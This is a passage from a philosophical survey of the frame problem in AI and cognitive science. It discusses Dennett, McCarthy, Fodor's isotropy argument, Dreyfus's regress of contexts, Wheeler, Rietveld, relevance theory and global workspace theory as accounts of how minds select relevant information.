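Somebody might build a robot that could make a midnight snack using circumscription or some other logic for default reasoning. Dennett doubts that this would tell us how people do it. He compares such a design to a wheel, which gives the essay its title. Wheels are excellent technology, but living things don't have them, apart from the rotating tails of some microscopic organisms. One likely reason is that an animal's blood vessels and nerves can't easily cross the gap between an axle and a wheel that turns on it. A cognitive wheel is a proposal about how thinking works that is similarly "profoundly unbiological", however clever it may be as engineering.

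Dennett admits that the concept is vague. He also rejects the crude complaint that programs can't model minds because computers are unlike brains. A model has to match the brain at some level below the everyday description of what people do, but nobody expects it to match right down to the program code. He worries that circumscription may not match the brain at any such level. We already knew that people jump to conclusions and ignore most of what they know. If the procedures that produce this behaviour in the program have no counterpart in the brain, the model can't explain how people do it.

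The charge is a serious objection to a psychological theory but matters very little for a robot, because a designer would be happy with a wheel that worked. Dennett attributes a defence of this kind to McCarthy, who held that formalising common sense can clarify what any reasoner has to achieve, whether or not brains achieve it the same way. Dennett took this defence seriously, but he also thought that, by 1984, the deductive approach had given designers something that worked only in deliberately trivial cases.

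Dennett also dismissed two alternatives of the time as handwaving. Some researchers wanted to describe the world in terms of histories and processes instead of a series of snapshots, and others hoped to use computers with many processors working in parallel. McCarthy likewise doubted that parallel machines would generate new ideas by themselves.

### McCarthy's objection to the name

McCarthy wrote in his notes that he agreed with almost all of the rest of the essay. His main complaint was about terminology. He wanted to keep "frame problem" for the narrow problem and find a more descriptive name for the general one. He agreed with McDermott that nonmonotonic reasoning had "essentially solved" the narrow problem. He wrote this in February 1985, before Hanks and McDermott published the Yale shooting problem, which showed that he was too optimistic about the solutions then available. Later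 work has largely supported his view.

McCarthy did not think that the general problem was close to a solution. He pointed out that Dennett's image of a robot as a walking encyclopedia leaves out the mechanism that would use the knowledge, since an encyclopedia on its own "won't do anything". He had in mind the kind of reasoning program he had proposed in 1958, but he conceded that no such program existed and that building one faced "poorly understood difficulties". Even a Missouri program, which would only have to check somebody else's argument for going to the fridge, would not be easy to write.

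Several later writers have kept the two problems apart as McCarthy wanted, though not always under his names. Miracchi, in *Updating the Frame Problem*, distinguishes a "Narrow Frame Problem" from a "Generalized Frame Problem". Lormand (1998), in his encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem*, reports that McDermott and Hayes both protested that the philosophers' questions were unrelated to the original problem. He himself considers the resemblance superficial, but adds that a computational account of human thinking will have to answer those questions somehow.

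McCarthy was right that a shared name caused confusion. Of the proposed replacements, he preferred McDermott's "prediction problem", because he took Dennett to be asking how to express facts about the consequences of actions and events. That name fits R1, which failed to predict that the bomb would come along. It doesn't fit the R1D1 of the thought experiment, which had every prediction it needed, with the correct probabilities, but could not find the one about the bomb before it went off.

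## Fodor's argument that any belief may bear on any other

Dennett thought that nobody yet knew how to build a robot that finds the right knowledge in time. Fodor made the stronger claim that classical computation, which applies formal rules to sentence-like symbols, cannot explain how people do it. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, describe him as the founding father of the theory he was attacking. He still thought the theory would work for perception and language, but he doubted that it would work for what he called central systems, which combine information from the different senses, settle what to believe and plan what to do.

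### Perception and thought

A process is informationally encapsulated if it can draw on only a restricted part of what the person knows. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, uses the blink reflex as an example. If a friend you trust completely jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink even though you know the finger will stop short, because the reflex has no access to your opinion of your friend.

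Unlike a reflex, perception involves drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence, but Fodor argues that it is encapsulated too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length end in arrowheads that open in opposite directions, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer after a person measures both lines, because the visual system works out the lengths without using what the person has learned.

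Fodor calls a system of this kind a module, and compares it to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features that he associated with modules in his 1983 book, including speed and a fixed neural architecture, but he regarded encapsulation as essential. Encapsulation protects a module from the relevance problem, because a module with a small enough database can check everything in it. Fodor thought that encapsulation suited perception, because an animal that saw whatever it expected or hoped to see would soon die.

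Thinking can't work within such limits. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, gives the example of wondering whether there is beer in a friend's fridge. The result of tonight's football game, which seems unrelated, is relevant if your friend's team was playing and he drinks too much whenever it wins. A system that kept football and fridges in separate databases would miss the connection. Fodor calls reasoning isotropic when any piece of knowledge could turn out to bear on any question, depending on what else the reasoner believes.

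Fodor took science as his model. Until Newton, nobody knew that the motions of ordinary objects on Earth were related to those of the planets, and no rule set in advance could have led astronomers to look for the connection. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor calls analogical reasoning "isotropy in the purest form", because an analogy carries information between subjects that people had assumed were unrelated.

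Scientists also judge a hypothesis partly by its effect on everything else they accept. They prefer one that keeps the whole theory simple and doesn't force them to abandon much of it. Fodor calls properties such as simplicity Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. They belong to a set of beliefs as a whole, so scientists can't assess them by examining the hypothesis alone.

### The argument

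Fodor developed his argument in works of 1983, 1987 and 2000. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Deciding what to believe is isotropic, and it depends on properties of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity.
2. Classical computation responds only to the local form of the symbols it operates on.
3. To take account of the whole system, a classical computer must therefore consult everything, which takes too long, or use shortcuts, which presuppose a judgement about what is relevant.
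4. So classical computation does not explain central thought.

Fodor also relies on people being reasonably good at this. His evidence, in a 2008 line that Chow quotes, was "witness our not all being dead".

Samuels (2018), in *Classical Computational Models*, illustrates the second premise with the multiplication children learn at school. A pupil who switched from Arabic to Roman numerals would need a different procedure, even though the numbers would be the same.

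In 2000 Fodor applied this argument to a traveller planning a trip to Chicago. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates the plan a great deal if she meant to sail, but not if she meant to drive. The mental sentence that expresses the thought has the same form in both cases, so Fodor concluded that its form can't determine how much the thought complicates a plan. To work that out, a computer would have to consider more than the sentence, perhaps everything the traveller believes.

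Fodor had already concluded in 1983 that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. He called this the "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science".

### How much of science one person can do

In *On Fodor's Problem* (2003), Carruthers objects that Fodor makes his problem look harder than it is by comparing the mind to science. Scientists work together and in public, using books, records and diagrams, and their theories take months or centuries to change. An individual thinks for seconds or minutes, often without aids, so there is no reason to suppose that one unaided person can do what science does.

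Carruthers describes a more modest way of checking a new claim. If somebody tells you that buffaloes are dangerous, you search your memory for beliefs about buffaloes and about harmless things, and look for a direct conflict. You also draw some inferences from the claim and search again with those. This method will miss some conflicts, as people do. In a similar reply, which Chow discusses, Samuels suggested that people fail to judge the simplicity of a theory in just those cases where they would have to consult too many of their beliefs. If so, their failures are the ones a classical theory would predict.

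Fuller and Samuels (2014), in *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition*, add that Fodor confuses several different claims about holism. For example, a claim about what could count against a hypothesis is different from a claim about what a scientist has to examine before accepting it. Any fact might turn out to be evidence against a theory of the planets, but astronomers don't check every fact.

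Fodor would reject the contrast between science and everyday thought, because he held that scientific discovery is ordinary higher thinking "writ large". The objection still weakens half of his first premise. People probably don't weigh their whole system of beliefs, so nobody has to explain how they compute its simplicity. But isotropy doesn't require anyone to weigh everything. In the fridge example, you need only one belief about football, and the difficulty is that the belief you need could have been about anything.

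Carruthers also accepts Fodor's premise that a system which had to consult all of a person's beliefs would be far too slow, and infers that the mind consists largely or entirely of modules. Some of the modules he proposes can take in thoughts on any subject, but use only a narrow database to process them. He therefore has to explain how such modules could together produce thinking as flexible as ours.

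### Comparing one symbol with another

Fodor's reasoning about the windless day also assumes that if a belief's form determines what it contributes to a plan, the belief must complicate every plan by the same amount. Ludwig and Schneider reply that the same contribution can have different results. Adding a gram to the Moon barely changes its size, but adding the same mass to a star on the verge of collapse could make the star shrink enormously.

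Fodor had accepted something similar about word counts. Adding "John loves Mary" to a text always adds three words, but whether the total becomes odd or even depends on the text. He denied that simplicity works like this, but an example like one of Ludwig and Schneider's shows that it can. Suppose a shape made of equal squares is simpler the fewer sides it has. Adding a square in the notch of an L made from three squares produces one large square, which reduces the number of sides from six to four. Adding the same square to the outside of the L's corner instead produces a T with eight sides.

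A planning program can treat symbols in the same way. Suppose it has a rule that adds a step to the plan for finding a boat with an engine if the database contains both `no_wind(tomorrow)` and `travel_by(sail)`. If the database contains `travel_by(car)` instead of `travel_by(sail)`, the rule doesn't apply and the plan stays the same. The symbol `no_wind(tomorrow)` has the same form in both databases, and the program responds only to the forms of symbols.

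Fodor considered letting a symbol's relations to other symbols affect what it does, but he thought the theory would then no longer be classical, because classical operations depend on the internal parts of a representation. Ludwig and Schneider answer that their examples don't need relational properties. The result depends on the forms of several symbols and on their arrangement, just as what happens to the star depends on the mass of the gram and of everything already there. This seems right, and it removes Fodor's reason for thinking that classical computation can't assess simplicity even in principle.

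It doesn't remove the worry about time. A program can compare two symbols only after it has retrieved both, and a million beliefs make about 500 billion pairs. Ludwig and Schneider separate this worry, the relevance problem, from the argument about simplicity, and regard it as an empirical puzzle that further research might solve. In *Yes, it does*, Schneider also argues that the problem is a serious research issue but doesn't justify Fodor's pessimism.

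### Shortcuts and search engines

People clearly don't consult everything they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they often fail to foresee consequences they had all the information to derive, as novice chess players do. Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality allows for this. A boundedly rational system does what it can with limited time and memory. It often satisfices, meaning it stops searching as soon as it finds something good enough.

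Samuels concluded that computation can be fast without being encapsulated, as long as it is frugal. A system might be able to use anything it knows while consulting very little of it on any one occasion.

Web search engines are the standard example of searching a large memory without examining every item. Given the words "banana" and "mandolin", an engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page, among several billion, that mentions both. It has indexed the pages beforehand, so it doesn't need to read them when the request arrives. Classical models of the mind almost always assume something comparable. Samuels notes that they give the mind a memory with addresses, so that it can go straight to an item, whereas the tape of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has no addresses.

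So a system can have access to everything without examining everything. But someone had to type in the search terms "banana" and "mandolin". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the real puzzle is how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its problem.

An index can help a little with this too. Searching for "beer" together with your friend's name might retrieve the belief that he drinks when his team wins. That belief mentions his team, so a second search could retrieve the result of the game. But the first search also retrieves everything else you know about your friend and beer. If each belief leads to fifty others, four steps lead to more than six million, and the system still has to determine which to follow.

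Fodor made two replies to philosophers who relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb. In 2000 he argued that choosing a heuristic for a problem is itself a problem, which needs another heuristic, and so on. In 2008 he argued that the "sleeping dog" strategy only makes sense within a particular situation, and that distinguishing one situation from another requires judging what is relevant. Chow finds both replies weak. A few superficial features could be enough to identify the situation or trigger a heuristic, or the brain might apply the heuristic without choosing it. These methods will sometimes fail, but that is no objection to heuristics, since nobody claimed they were infallible.

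Chow makes a better objection with the example of a system that considers only the top three items on its grocery list, whatever problem it faces. The system would be very fast but useless for almost every task except shopping. The heuristics in working programs do better because the programmers had already determined which information was relevant to which task. Similarly, the term "satisficing" doesn't explain how a system recognises a result that is good enough. Bounded rationality therefore explains how people can finish thinking in time, but not why they so often consider the relevant information.

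### Questions that Fodor runs together

Chow traces much of the confusion to the number of different problems that people call the frame problem. He distinguishes six, including the logical one. Four of them matter most for Fodor's argument, and all four arise in the case of the fridge:

| Problem | The question about the fridge |
|---|---|
| Updating beliefs | Your friend's team has won. Which of your beliefs should change? |
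| Limiting what gets considered | How do you avoid going through everything you know about your friend? |
| Considering the right things | How do you come to think of the game, and not of his shoe size? |
| Organising knowledge | How must you store what you know for the game to come to mind when you wonder about the beer? |

Fodor is right that heuristics can limit what a system considers but don't by themselves ensure that it considers the right things. But Chow argues that people don't solve that problem either. The number of hairs on Caesar's head on the day he died might conceivably bear on the economy over the next five years, and nobody will ever know that number. Scientists do try not to miss anything relevant, which is partly why science takes teams and a long time, and they still make mistakes. In everyday life, people settle for information that is useful enough.

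Chow therefore thinks the problem is to explain how people organise their knowledge. He compares memory to a bookcase with hundreds of books. You can find *The Hound of the Baskervilles* quickly by looking under Doyle if the books are ordered by author, but if they are in random order, no search method will be nearly as fast, except by luck.

Chow is right that Fodor can't demand a guarantee that nothing relevant has been missed. But Chow's own standard shifts. He defines the problem as how a system considers mostly what is relevant, which people seem to manage, and then calls it unsolvable because nobody can be certain that they have missed nothing. If we keep to his definition, much of Fodor's question remains as the question about organisation, and Chow admits that we struggle to understand how people do this. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*,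 reach a similar position. They call Fodor's version of the problem "the loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all" and concede that their own theory doesn't solve it, but they think the concerns behind it deserve an answer.

So Fodor has not shown that classical computation can't explain central thought. He sometimes made a more cautious case, writing in 2000 that forty years of research had revealed a pattern in where the computational theory succeeds and where it fails. That is a reasonable point, but it is evidence about what researchers had managed by then.

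### Fridgeons and grue

In 1987, Fodor attacked the common-sense law of inertia using the example of "fridgeons", which he defined as particles that exist while his fridge is on. Whether switching off the fridge leaves most things unchanged depends on whether being a fridgeon counts as a property.

The one line that a logical theory needs for fridgeons is:

`fridgeon(x, s) ↔ particle(x) ∧ on(fridge, s)`

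Switching off the fridge changes the fluent `on`, and the program can use this definition to work out whether any particular particle is a fridgeon. The number of axioms does not depend on the number of particles. A STRIPS-style database that stored a separate statement for each particle would have to update them all, but the designer could avoid this by treating `fridgeon` as a derived predicate.

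Goodman's word "grue" (green before a certain time, blue after it) is a problem for inertia as well as for induction. An emerald that is green shortly before that time is also grue. If we apply the law of inertia to "green", the emerald stays green, but if we apply it to "grue", the emerald stays grue and so turns blue without anybody touching it. A program with a frame default for each word would have two extensions, one with a green emerald and one with a blue emerald, and nothing in the logic would favour either.

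The designer can prevent this by letting only "green" and "blue" persist by default, and defining "grue" in terms of them. The logic then gives the expected answers. But the designer has to know which properties to treat this way, and can't learn that from the logic.

Gryz suggests that choosing the right properties may just be the relevance problem again. He points out that even a perfectly natural property can change all the time. Elementary particles constantly move, and we ignore their locations because these are irrelevant to almost anything we do. His suggestion is plausible for fridgeons but less plausible for "grue", because someone who wants to know what colour the emerald will be can't dismiss either prediction as irrelevant. The choice of properties affects what a reasoner expects to happen, and the reasoner needs some expectations before it can select the relevant ones.

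Fodor saw the same difficulty in science. Scientists try to accommodate new data with the smallest possible change to their existing theory, but the size of a change depends on the notation the theory is written in, and nobody has a general method for finding the right notation. He complained that AI programmers decide "case by case" which properties go into the database and have no principled way to justify leaving fridgeons out.

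## Dreyfus and the regress of contexts

Fodor accepted that thoughts are sentence-like symbols in the head, and concluded that nobody knew how a mind finds the relevant ones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had been criticising AI since the 1960s, blamed the problem on that view of thought. In his view, skilled people don't search a store of neutral facts for the ones that matter, and a machine that has to search this way will never finish.

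### Taking a cup from a cupboard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, what matters about the movement depends on the robot's job. The movement and its effects are the same whether the robot is making tea or cleaning the cupboard. If it is making tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup from the pot. If it is cleaning, it matters more that the patch of shelf where the cup stood is now bare.

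The designer can write one rule for tea and another for cleaning, but the robot then has to work out which job is under way. It might look for signs, such as a steaming kettle or a wet cloth, but people also boil water for scrubbing and use cloths to dry cups. The kettle is a better sign of tea if visitors have just arrived, so the robot checks for visitors and finds two unfamiliar coats in the hall. On a Sunday afternoon the coats probably belong to guests, but on a Tuesday morning they may belong to plumbers. At every step, the robot also needs some reason to look at coats and kettles instead of the wallpaper.

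Dreyfus argued that facts are relevant only in a context. A program can recognise a context only by its relevant features, and it needs a wider context to tell which features those are. The AI researcher therefore faces what Dreyfus called "a regress of contexts". His example was a program analysing a picture. To take two dots for eyes, it must already have recognised a face. To separate the face from shadows and highlights, it must expect faces, as it would in a domestic scene. And it must recognise the scene as a social one, or it might analyse the clouds instead of the people.

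Most robots are given orders, and an order to make tea would settle the robot's first question. But the robot would still have to recognise for itself when the situation has changed. If there are ants on the shelf where the cup stood, for example, the state of the shelf starts to matter to someone making tea, even though the order doesn't mention ants.

A faster computer would not solve Dreyfus's regress, because each rule for selecting what is relevant needs another rule to select it. Fodor's worry about relevance, by contrast, was largely that there are too many beliefs to go through in time.

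### Hearing a motorcycle

Dreyfus took his diagnosis from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger observed that people hear a motorcycle or a woodpecker tapping without first hearing a pure noise and working out what it is. Hearing only the noise takes a special effort. In the same way, a practised typist is hardly aware of the keyboard as an object. Dreyfus concluded that skilled people find themselves in a situation that already matters to them and respond to what it requires, so they need no rules for adding significance to neutral facts.

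Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, finds several complaints about symbolic AI in this diagnosis. One is that nobody could finish describing a context, because everything in it gets its significance from other things. The philosopher's computer, for example, is connected to his office and the paper he is writing, but also to his son's computer games, and so to being a good parent and taking the boy to football. Another complaint is that skill is knowing how to do something, which Dreyfus thought could not be reduced to knowing facts.

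The complaint Wheeler considers most important is about the materials a system starts with. His example is David Marr's theory of vision, in which the visual system begins with an array of light intensities and works out the three-dimensional shapes of objects. Neither the array nor the shapes have anything to do with what the viewer is trying to do. Something else, such as a rule of thumb, has to supply the relevance. But if it also has no built-in connection to the situation, the system needs another item to determine when to apply it.

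The complaint about skill is the weakest of these. Even a symbolic program does not store everything it can do as a list of facts. STRIPS, for example, deletes a statement when an action requires it, without using another statement about how to delete.

Heidegger's observation doesn't prove much on its own either, because people might be unaware of the work their ears and brains do before they hear a motorcycle. Dreyfus conceded as early as 1972 that behaviour could come from rules that people follow unconsciously. He relied on the regress to show that such rules must eventually depend on something other than more rules.

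He also used an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor to show what the alternative might be. A gambler hears that a jockey's mother died yesterday and sees at once that the horse is now a worse bet. Nobody would have filed under "betting on horses" the fact that bereaved people often perform badly. A program that instead collected all its stored facts about jockeys, men and horses would also retrieve facts about centaurs. Taylor explains that the gambler knows what it is to strain to win, and can therefore think of any number of ways the effort might fail without having stored each one. This describes well what gamblers can do, but it doesn't explain how a general sense of effort produces the thought of grief when grief is relevant.

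### Robots without a stored model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had a practical alternative to stored descriptions. His robots repeatedly sensed their surroundings and reacted to what they found, without keeping a detailed model of the world, which is hard to build and keep up to date. Such a robot looks for a spoon when it needs one, instead of storing a statement about the spoon's location that could become false when it moves the cup.

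Dreyfus approved of doing without the model, but thought that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he objects that they respond only to "fixed isolable features of the environment". If the designer connects the sight of a cup to a grasping movement, the robot will grasp cups whether it is making tea or cleaning. It faces no regress of contexts because it doesn't recognise contexts. Frequent sensing also helps only with what the robot can sense now, and a robot that keeps no record of yesterday can't take into account that the milk ran out.

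Dreyfus found a more promising model in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on smell. Freeman described the brain as a system with attractors, which are patterns of activity that a system settles into from many different starting points. Attractors are like valleys in a landscape. A ball released anywhere on a valley's slopes rolls to the bottom. Similarly, a sniff starts the brain's activity somewhere on a slope, and the activity settles into the corresponding pattern. Experience changes the attractors. Freeman reported that when an animal learns a new odour, the patterns for all the other odours also shift a little.

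According to Freeman, these patterns correspond to what a smell means for the animal, such as food to eat or a predator to run from, rather than to the odour itself. The animal's needs also change the landscape before any smell arrives. Dreyfus gives the example of a male that has just eaten and is ready to mate, whose brain is already less responsive to the smell of food and more responsive to the smell of females. If this is right, the animal never perceives a neutral smell and then has to look up its relevance.

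It is much less clear that the same account works for a kitchen. Evolution had a very long time to connect hunger and mating to smells, and Freeman's evidence doesn't show how a landscape of this sort would distinguish tea from spring cleaning. Dreyfus suggested that situations which have mattered in the past stay at the edge of a person's experience and can draw their attention. That could explain why someone scrubbing a shelf turns round when the kettle whistles. It is harder to see how it would explain someone noticing the relevance of something that has never mattered before, which was the case that most impressed Fodor.

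### Relevance within a context and between contexts

Wheeler agrees with much of Dreyfus's diagnosis but doesn't think it gives scientists enough to work with. Following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, he argues that researchers are right to keep a troubled approach until they have a workable rival. Hearing that the problem doesn't arise for human beings doesn't help them unless someone can describe a mechanism for which it doesn't arise.

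He divides the relevance problem in two. The intra-context problem is how a mechanism could act flexibly and appropriately within a single context. The inter-context problem is how it could do so when new contexts keep arising and nobody can know in advance how many.

Wheeler uses the example of crickets to address the intra-context problem. A female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song, and Barbara Webb built a robot to model this behaviour. The eardrum nearer the male vibrates more strongly, so the female can reach him by continually turning towards that side. Each ear connects to a nerve cell whose activity fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the song, so a sound with a different rhythm doesn't make her move. She therefore never has to identify a sound and then decide whether it is relevant, because only the relevant sound activates the mechanism.

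The cricket manages this without representing anything, but Wheeler's other example, a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and his colleagues built in 1992, does use representations. It heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. Its eye, which they modelled partly on a fly's, detects only motion, so the robot is blind when it stands still. As it moves, it makes a temporary map of the directions of obstacles. It then picks the clear heading closest to the light and starts again with a new map. It never works out an obstacle's shape or absolute position, so it treats a chair only as a region to steer away from.

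Mechanisms like these each do one job, and Wheeler accepts that a collection of them would not solve the inter-context problem. To solve it, he looks to systems whose parts continually change what the other parts do. In GasNets, a type of artificial neural network, simulated gases spread from some neurons and alter how any others nearby respond. The changed neurons then affect where gas is released next, so the network can reorganise itself on a large scale while it runs. Wheeler suggests that evolution or learning could tune such a system to deal with an open-ended series of new contexts.

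He admits that the evidence is "far from decisive", and it seems weaker than that. Researchers had evolved GasNets to control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, not to move between unanticipated tasks. The parts of a thunderstorm also influence each other, so mutual influence can show that a system is able to reorganise itself, but not why the result should suit the new situation.

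Dreyfus objected instead that Wheeler had kept too many representations, and that any approach that used them would have to face the frame problem "head on". He thought that all skilled action depends on a general familiarity with the world that involves no representation, and that a brain like the one Freeman describes could provide this familiarity both within contexts and between them. Wheeler conceded that he had neglected it, and agreed that representations would not explain how people switch contexts. But he still held that special-purpose mechanisms explain relevance within a context, whether or not they contain representations.

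On this last point Wheeler appears to be right. Franceschini's robot has a map but no regress, because its wiring sends the map to the part that chooses a heading, and nothing has to decide whether the map is relevant. The problem arises when a system stores information that it might use for anything, and so has to find a use for it. This could happen whether the information is stored as a sentence, a picture or a pattern of nerve activity.

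### Making the bed in someone else's house

Rietveld, in *Context-switching and responsiveness to real relevance*, sides with Dreyfus and argues that relevance within a context is not really relevance. He uses the idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that the environment offers a creature. While he types, an apple on his desk affords eating and a glass of water affords drinking. People mostly respond to the affordances that bear on what they need or care about. Several of these can attract them at once, which is how he comes to reach for the water in the middle of a sentence.

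His evidence comes from patients with damage to the frontal lobes, or to the deeper structures connected to them, who show utilization behaviour: they pick up and use familiar objects just because they see them. One patient, shown a bed in someone else's house, began to undress. Another ate the examiner's apple. Patients put on glasses they don't need. They perform each action competently and don't seem troubled by any of this. Such a patient, helping to clean the cupboard, might well take out the cup and make tea.

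Rietveld thinks these patients have just what Wheeler calls sensitivity within a context, and that it leads them to do irrelevant things. The same would be true of a cricket that followed a song while it was starving or while a predator approached. If we expand the context to include hunger and predators, we must also include whose bed it is, whether the patient is tired and whether the house is on fire. The context then becomes the whole situation, and the distinction between the two problems disappears.

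This is a strong argument against counting the cricket's mechanism as half of a solution. But the patients could also be evidence of two mechanisms, since one still works when the other has failed. Rietveld answers that the surviving mechanism normally depends on the damaged one, which prepares the senses to pick up what currently matters. He adds that some people with more extensive damage neither speak nor act, even though the system that responds to objects is intact. If he is right about the brain, a designer could not build the special-purpose mechanisms first and add sensitivity to the wider situation later.

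### Where the regress could end

The most direct reply to Dreyfus is that the regress may stop. The robot might prepare for tea when the kettle whistles, without any rule for deciding that whistles are relevant, because somebody built it that way or because it learned to. Every computer does something similar, since its processor carries out basic instructions without looking up a rule for how to do so.

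Dreyfus anticipated this reply in 1972. He argued that once we admit that some rules apply automatically, we have no reason to insist that skilled behaviour follows rules at any level. That is fair, and the admission is consistent with his own view. But it is also consistent with the classical view, since a mind could have automatic responses at the lowest level and rules at higher levels. So the regress refutes only the claim that every selection depends on an earlier one.

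Dreyfus also doubted that human beings have suitable starting points. A patch of red always has the same significance for a stickleback, but he thought nothing had a fixed significance for a human adult, because people outgrow or override the responses they are born with. This seems to ask too much of a starting point, which can be wrong and can serve as a default that further information overrides. People sometimes put the kettle on for guests who turn out to be plumbers, and a robot that made the same mistake would be doing no worse than a person.

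Besides the mistakes that shortcuts cause, we need to explain how useful ones leave out mostly the right things. Designers had written good shortcuts for chess and for small artificial worlds, where they could list the possible contexts beforehand. Dreyfus could reasonably question whether anyone could do the same for an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

One answer is that nobody has to write the contexts down. In 1972 Dreyfus left open whether a machine could start with simple responses, as a child does, and learn its way to intelligence. But he said that no type of program was available for everyday translation or for recognizing varied, distorted patterns. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, reconsider his critique now that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, handles image and text tasks at a human level. Such a network can find a face without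 first working through rules about rooms and weather. So Dreyfus was too pessimistic about what computers would do, although the method that succeeded owes little to the written hierarchies of contexts he attacked.

His positive account has a different weakness. When habit doesn't cover a problem, people can stop and think, and Dreyfus held that their "background familiarity with how things in the world behave" is enough for them to work out what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he doesn't explain how they do this. Someone who knows kitchens will notice the ants and see that they matter, probably without consulting any list, but calling this ability familiarity doesn't explain it.

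## Proposed accounts of how minds select what is relevant

Fodor and Dreyfus both thought that people are good at noticing what matters, but neither described a mechanism for this. Other researchers have tried to describe one. Their proposals come from the study of conversation, consciousness, causal judgement and living cells, so they weren't all designed to answer quite the same question.

### Conclusions gained and effort spent

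Sperber and Wilson use "relevance" as a technical term for how much a person gains by processing a piece of information. Information is more relevant when it lets the person form or revise more beliefs, and less relevant when this takes more effort. Suppose you hold a ticket in a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant than "you have won one of the prizes" because it implies the second statement and more, for no extra effort. It is also more relevant than a message stating that exactly one of two claims is true: that 49 isn't the square root of 2207, or that the $500 prize went to somebody else. The square root of 2207 is about 47, so the first claim is true, the second must be false, and you have won $500. This message supports the same conclusions as the plain one, but reaching them takes more effort.

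Sperber and Wilson accept the obvious difficulty that nobody can tell how much they will gain from a thought before they have had it. On their account, the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice and combines it with whatever comes to mind most readily. If new conclusions keep coming, the mind puts in more effort. If they stop after an initial grace period, it puts in less, and another line of thought takes over. The mind can do this without calculating any values, just as people adjust how hard they push a heavy door without measuring the force.

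Starting with what is easy helps only if ease is related to relevance, and Sperber and Wilson argue that evolution and learning have connected the two. People notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and their own children more than other people's. The sight of a snake brings up beliefs about snakes, and memory tends to store together things that people need together.

This method misses some relevant information. In one of Sperber and Wilson's examples, you are cooking for Granny and choose osso buco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food and has complained that you always serve her kedgeree. You also know she once said good veal was impossible to find, but this doesn't occur to you. Sperber and Wilson think ordinary reasoning is always like this. They add that if rationality required using all the relevant evidence in memory, it should also require using all the relevant evidence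 in libraries.

So Sperber and Wilson's theory doesn't need an advance estimate of the gain, but it does need a good starting point, which depends on how memory is organised. Chiappe and Kukla (1996), in *Context selection and the frame problem*, objected that Sperber and Wilson say little about which beliefs memory stores together. A defender could therefore explain any result by assuming a convenient grouping. Sperber and Wilson conceded that they had no theory of memory, but thought psychologists could test particular groupings by checking whether one idea makes another easier to recall.

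Sperber and Wilson's theory also has a problem measuring the gain from new conclusions. Switching on Fodor's fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so it yields an enormous number of them. Sperber and Wilson answer that nothing further follows from any of these, whereas learning that food has been in a fridge lets us infer that it will keep longer and taste different. This answer excludes conclusions about fridgeons but not arithmetical ones. Once R1D1 has worked out that a wheel will turn fourteen times, it can conclude that the wheel will turn more than thirteen times, an even number of times, and so on indefinitely, with little effort at each step. To exclude these conclusions, the theory has to count only the ones worth having, and it then needs an account of which those are.

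The theory is more convincing for conversation than for cases like the wagon with a bomb on it, which raises no expectations about how much there is to find. Someone who speaks to you implies that the remark is worth your attention, so you have some idea of how much to expect and can stop looking when you have found it. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025), which works towards a probabilistic model of the theory, treats these expectations as a rule for when to stop. It leaves open how to represent them, though one suggestion is to treat them as questions that the listener expects the remark to answer.

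### Specialists and a shared workspace

In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) trace Fodor's pessimism to his picture of a single central process that has to fetch each piece of information itself. They similarly call the design of Dennett's robot "absurd" because it works through a long list one item at a time. Their alternative uses global workspace theory, which Baars proposed in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness.

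According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialist processes that run at the same time. One might recognise faces and another might plan movements. They all receive whatever is in a shared workspace, and any of them can respond. The strongest response enters the workspace, which sends it to all the specialists, and the cycle repeats. The workspace has room for very little at once, so conscious thoughts come one after another even though most of the work happens in parallel.

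Shanahan and Baars use the example of someone who looks at an inkblot and sees an elephant. A process that detects elephant shapes is already running, and this blot activates it strongly, so the person doesn't have to ask whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and so on until they reach elephants.

Shanahan and Baars also consider analogy, which Fodor regarded as the purest case of isotropic thought. MAC/FAC, a computer model of how one situation reminds people of another, works in two stages. It first compares the present situation with every situation in memory, using a crude method that needs little computation, and then compares the structure of the best few matches in detail. With enough parallel hardware, it can search a million memories as quickly as ten. Shanahan and Baars prefer a later model, LISA, because its working memory handles one statement at a time while all of long-term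 memory responds in parallel, much as in the workspace. Parallel hardware doesn't solve the problem for every model of analogy. They found only modest support for their view in a third model, ARCS, whose worst-case running time on an ordinary serial computer grows with the square of the number of stored situations.

Brain imaging provides some evidence for the broadcasting. When experimenters flash a word so that people don't consciously see it, the word activates mainly the visual areas that deal with words. When people do see the word, it also activates regions further forward in the brain. This supports the claim that conscious information spreads widely, but it doesn't show that the information that spreads is relevant.

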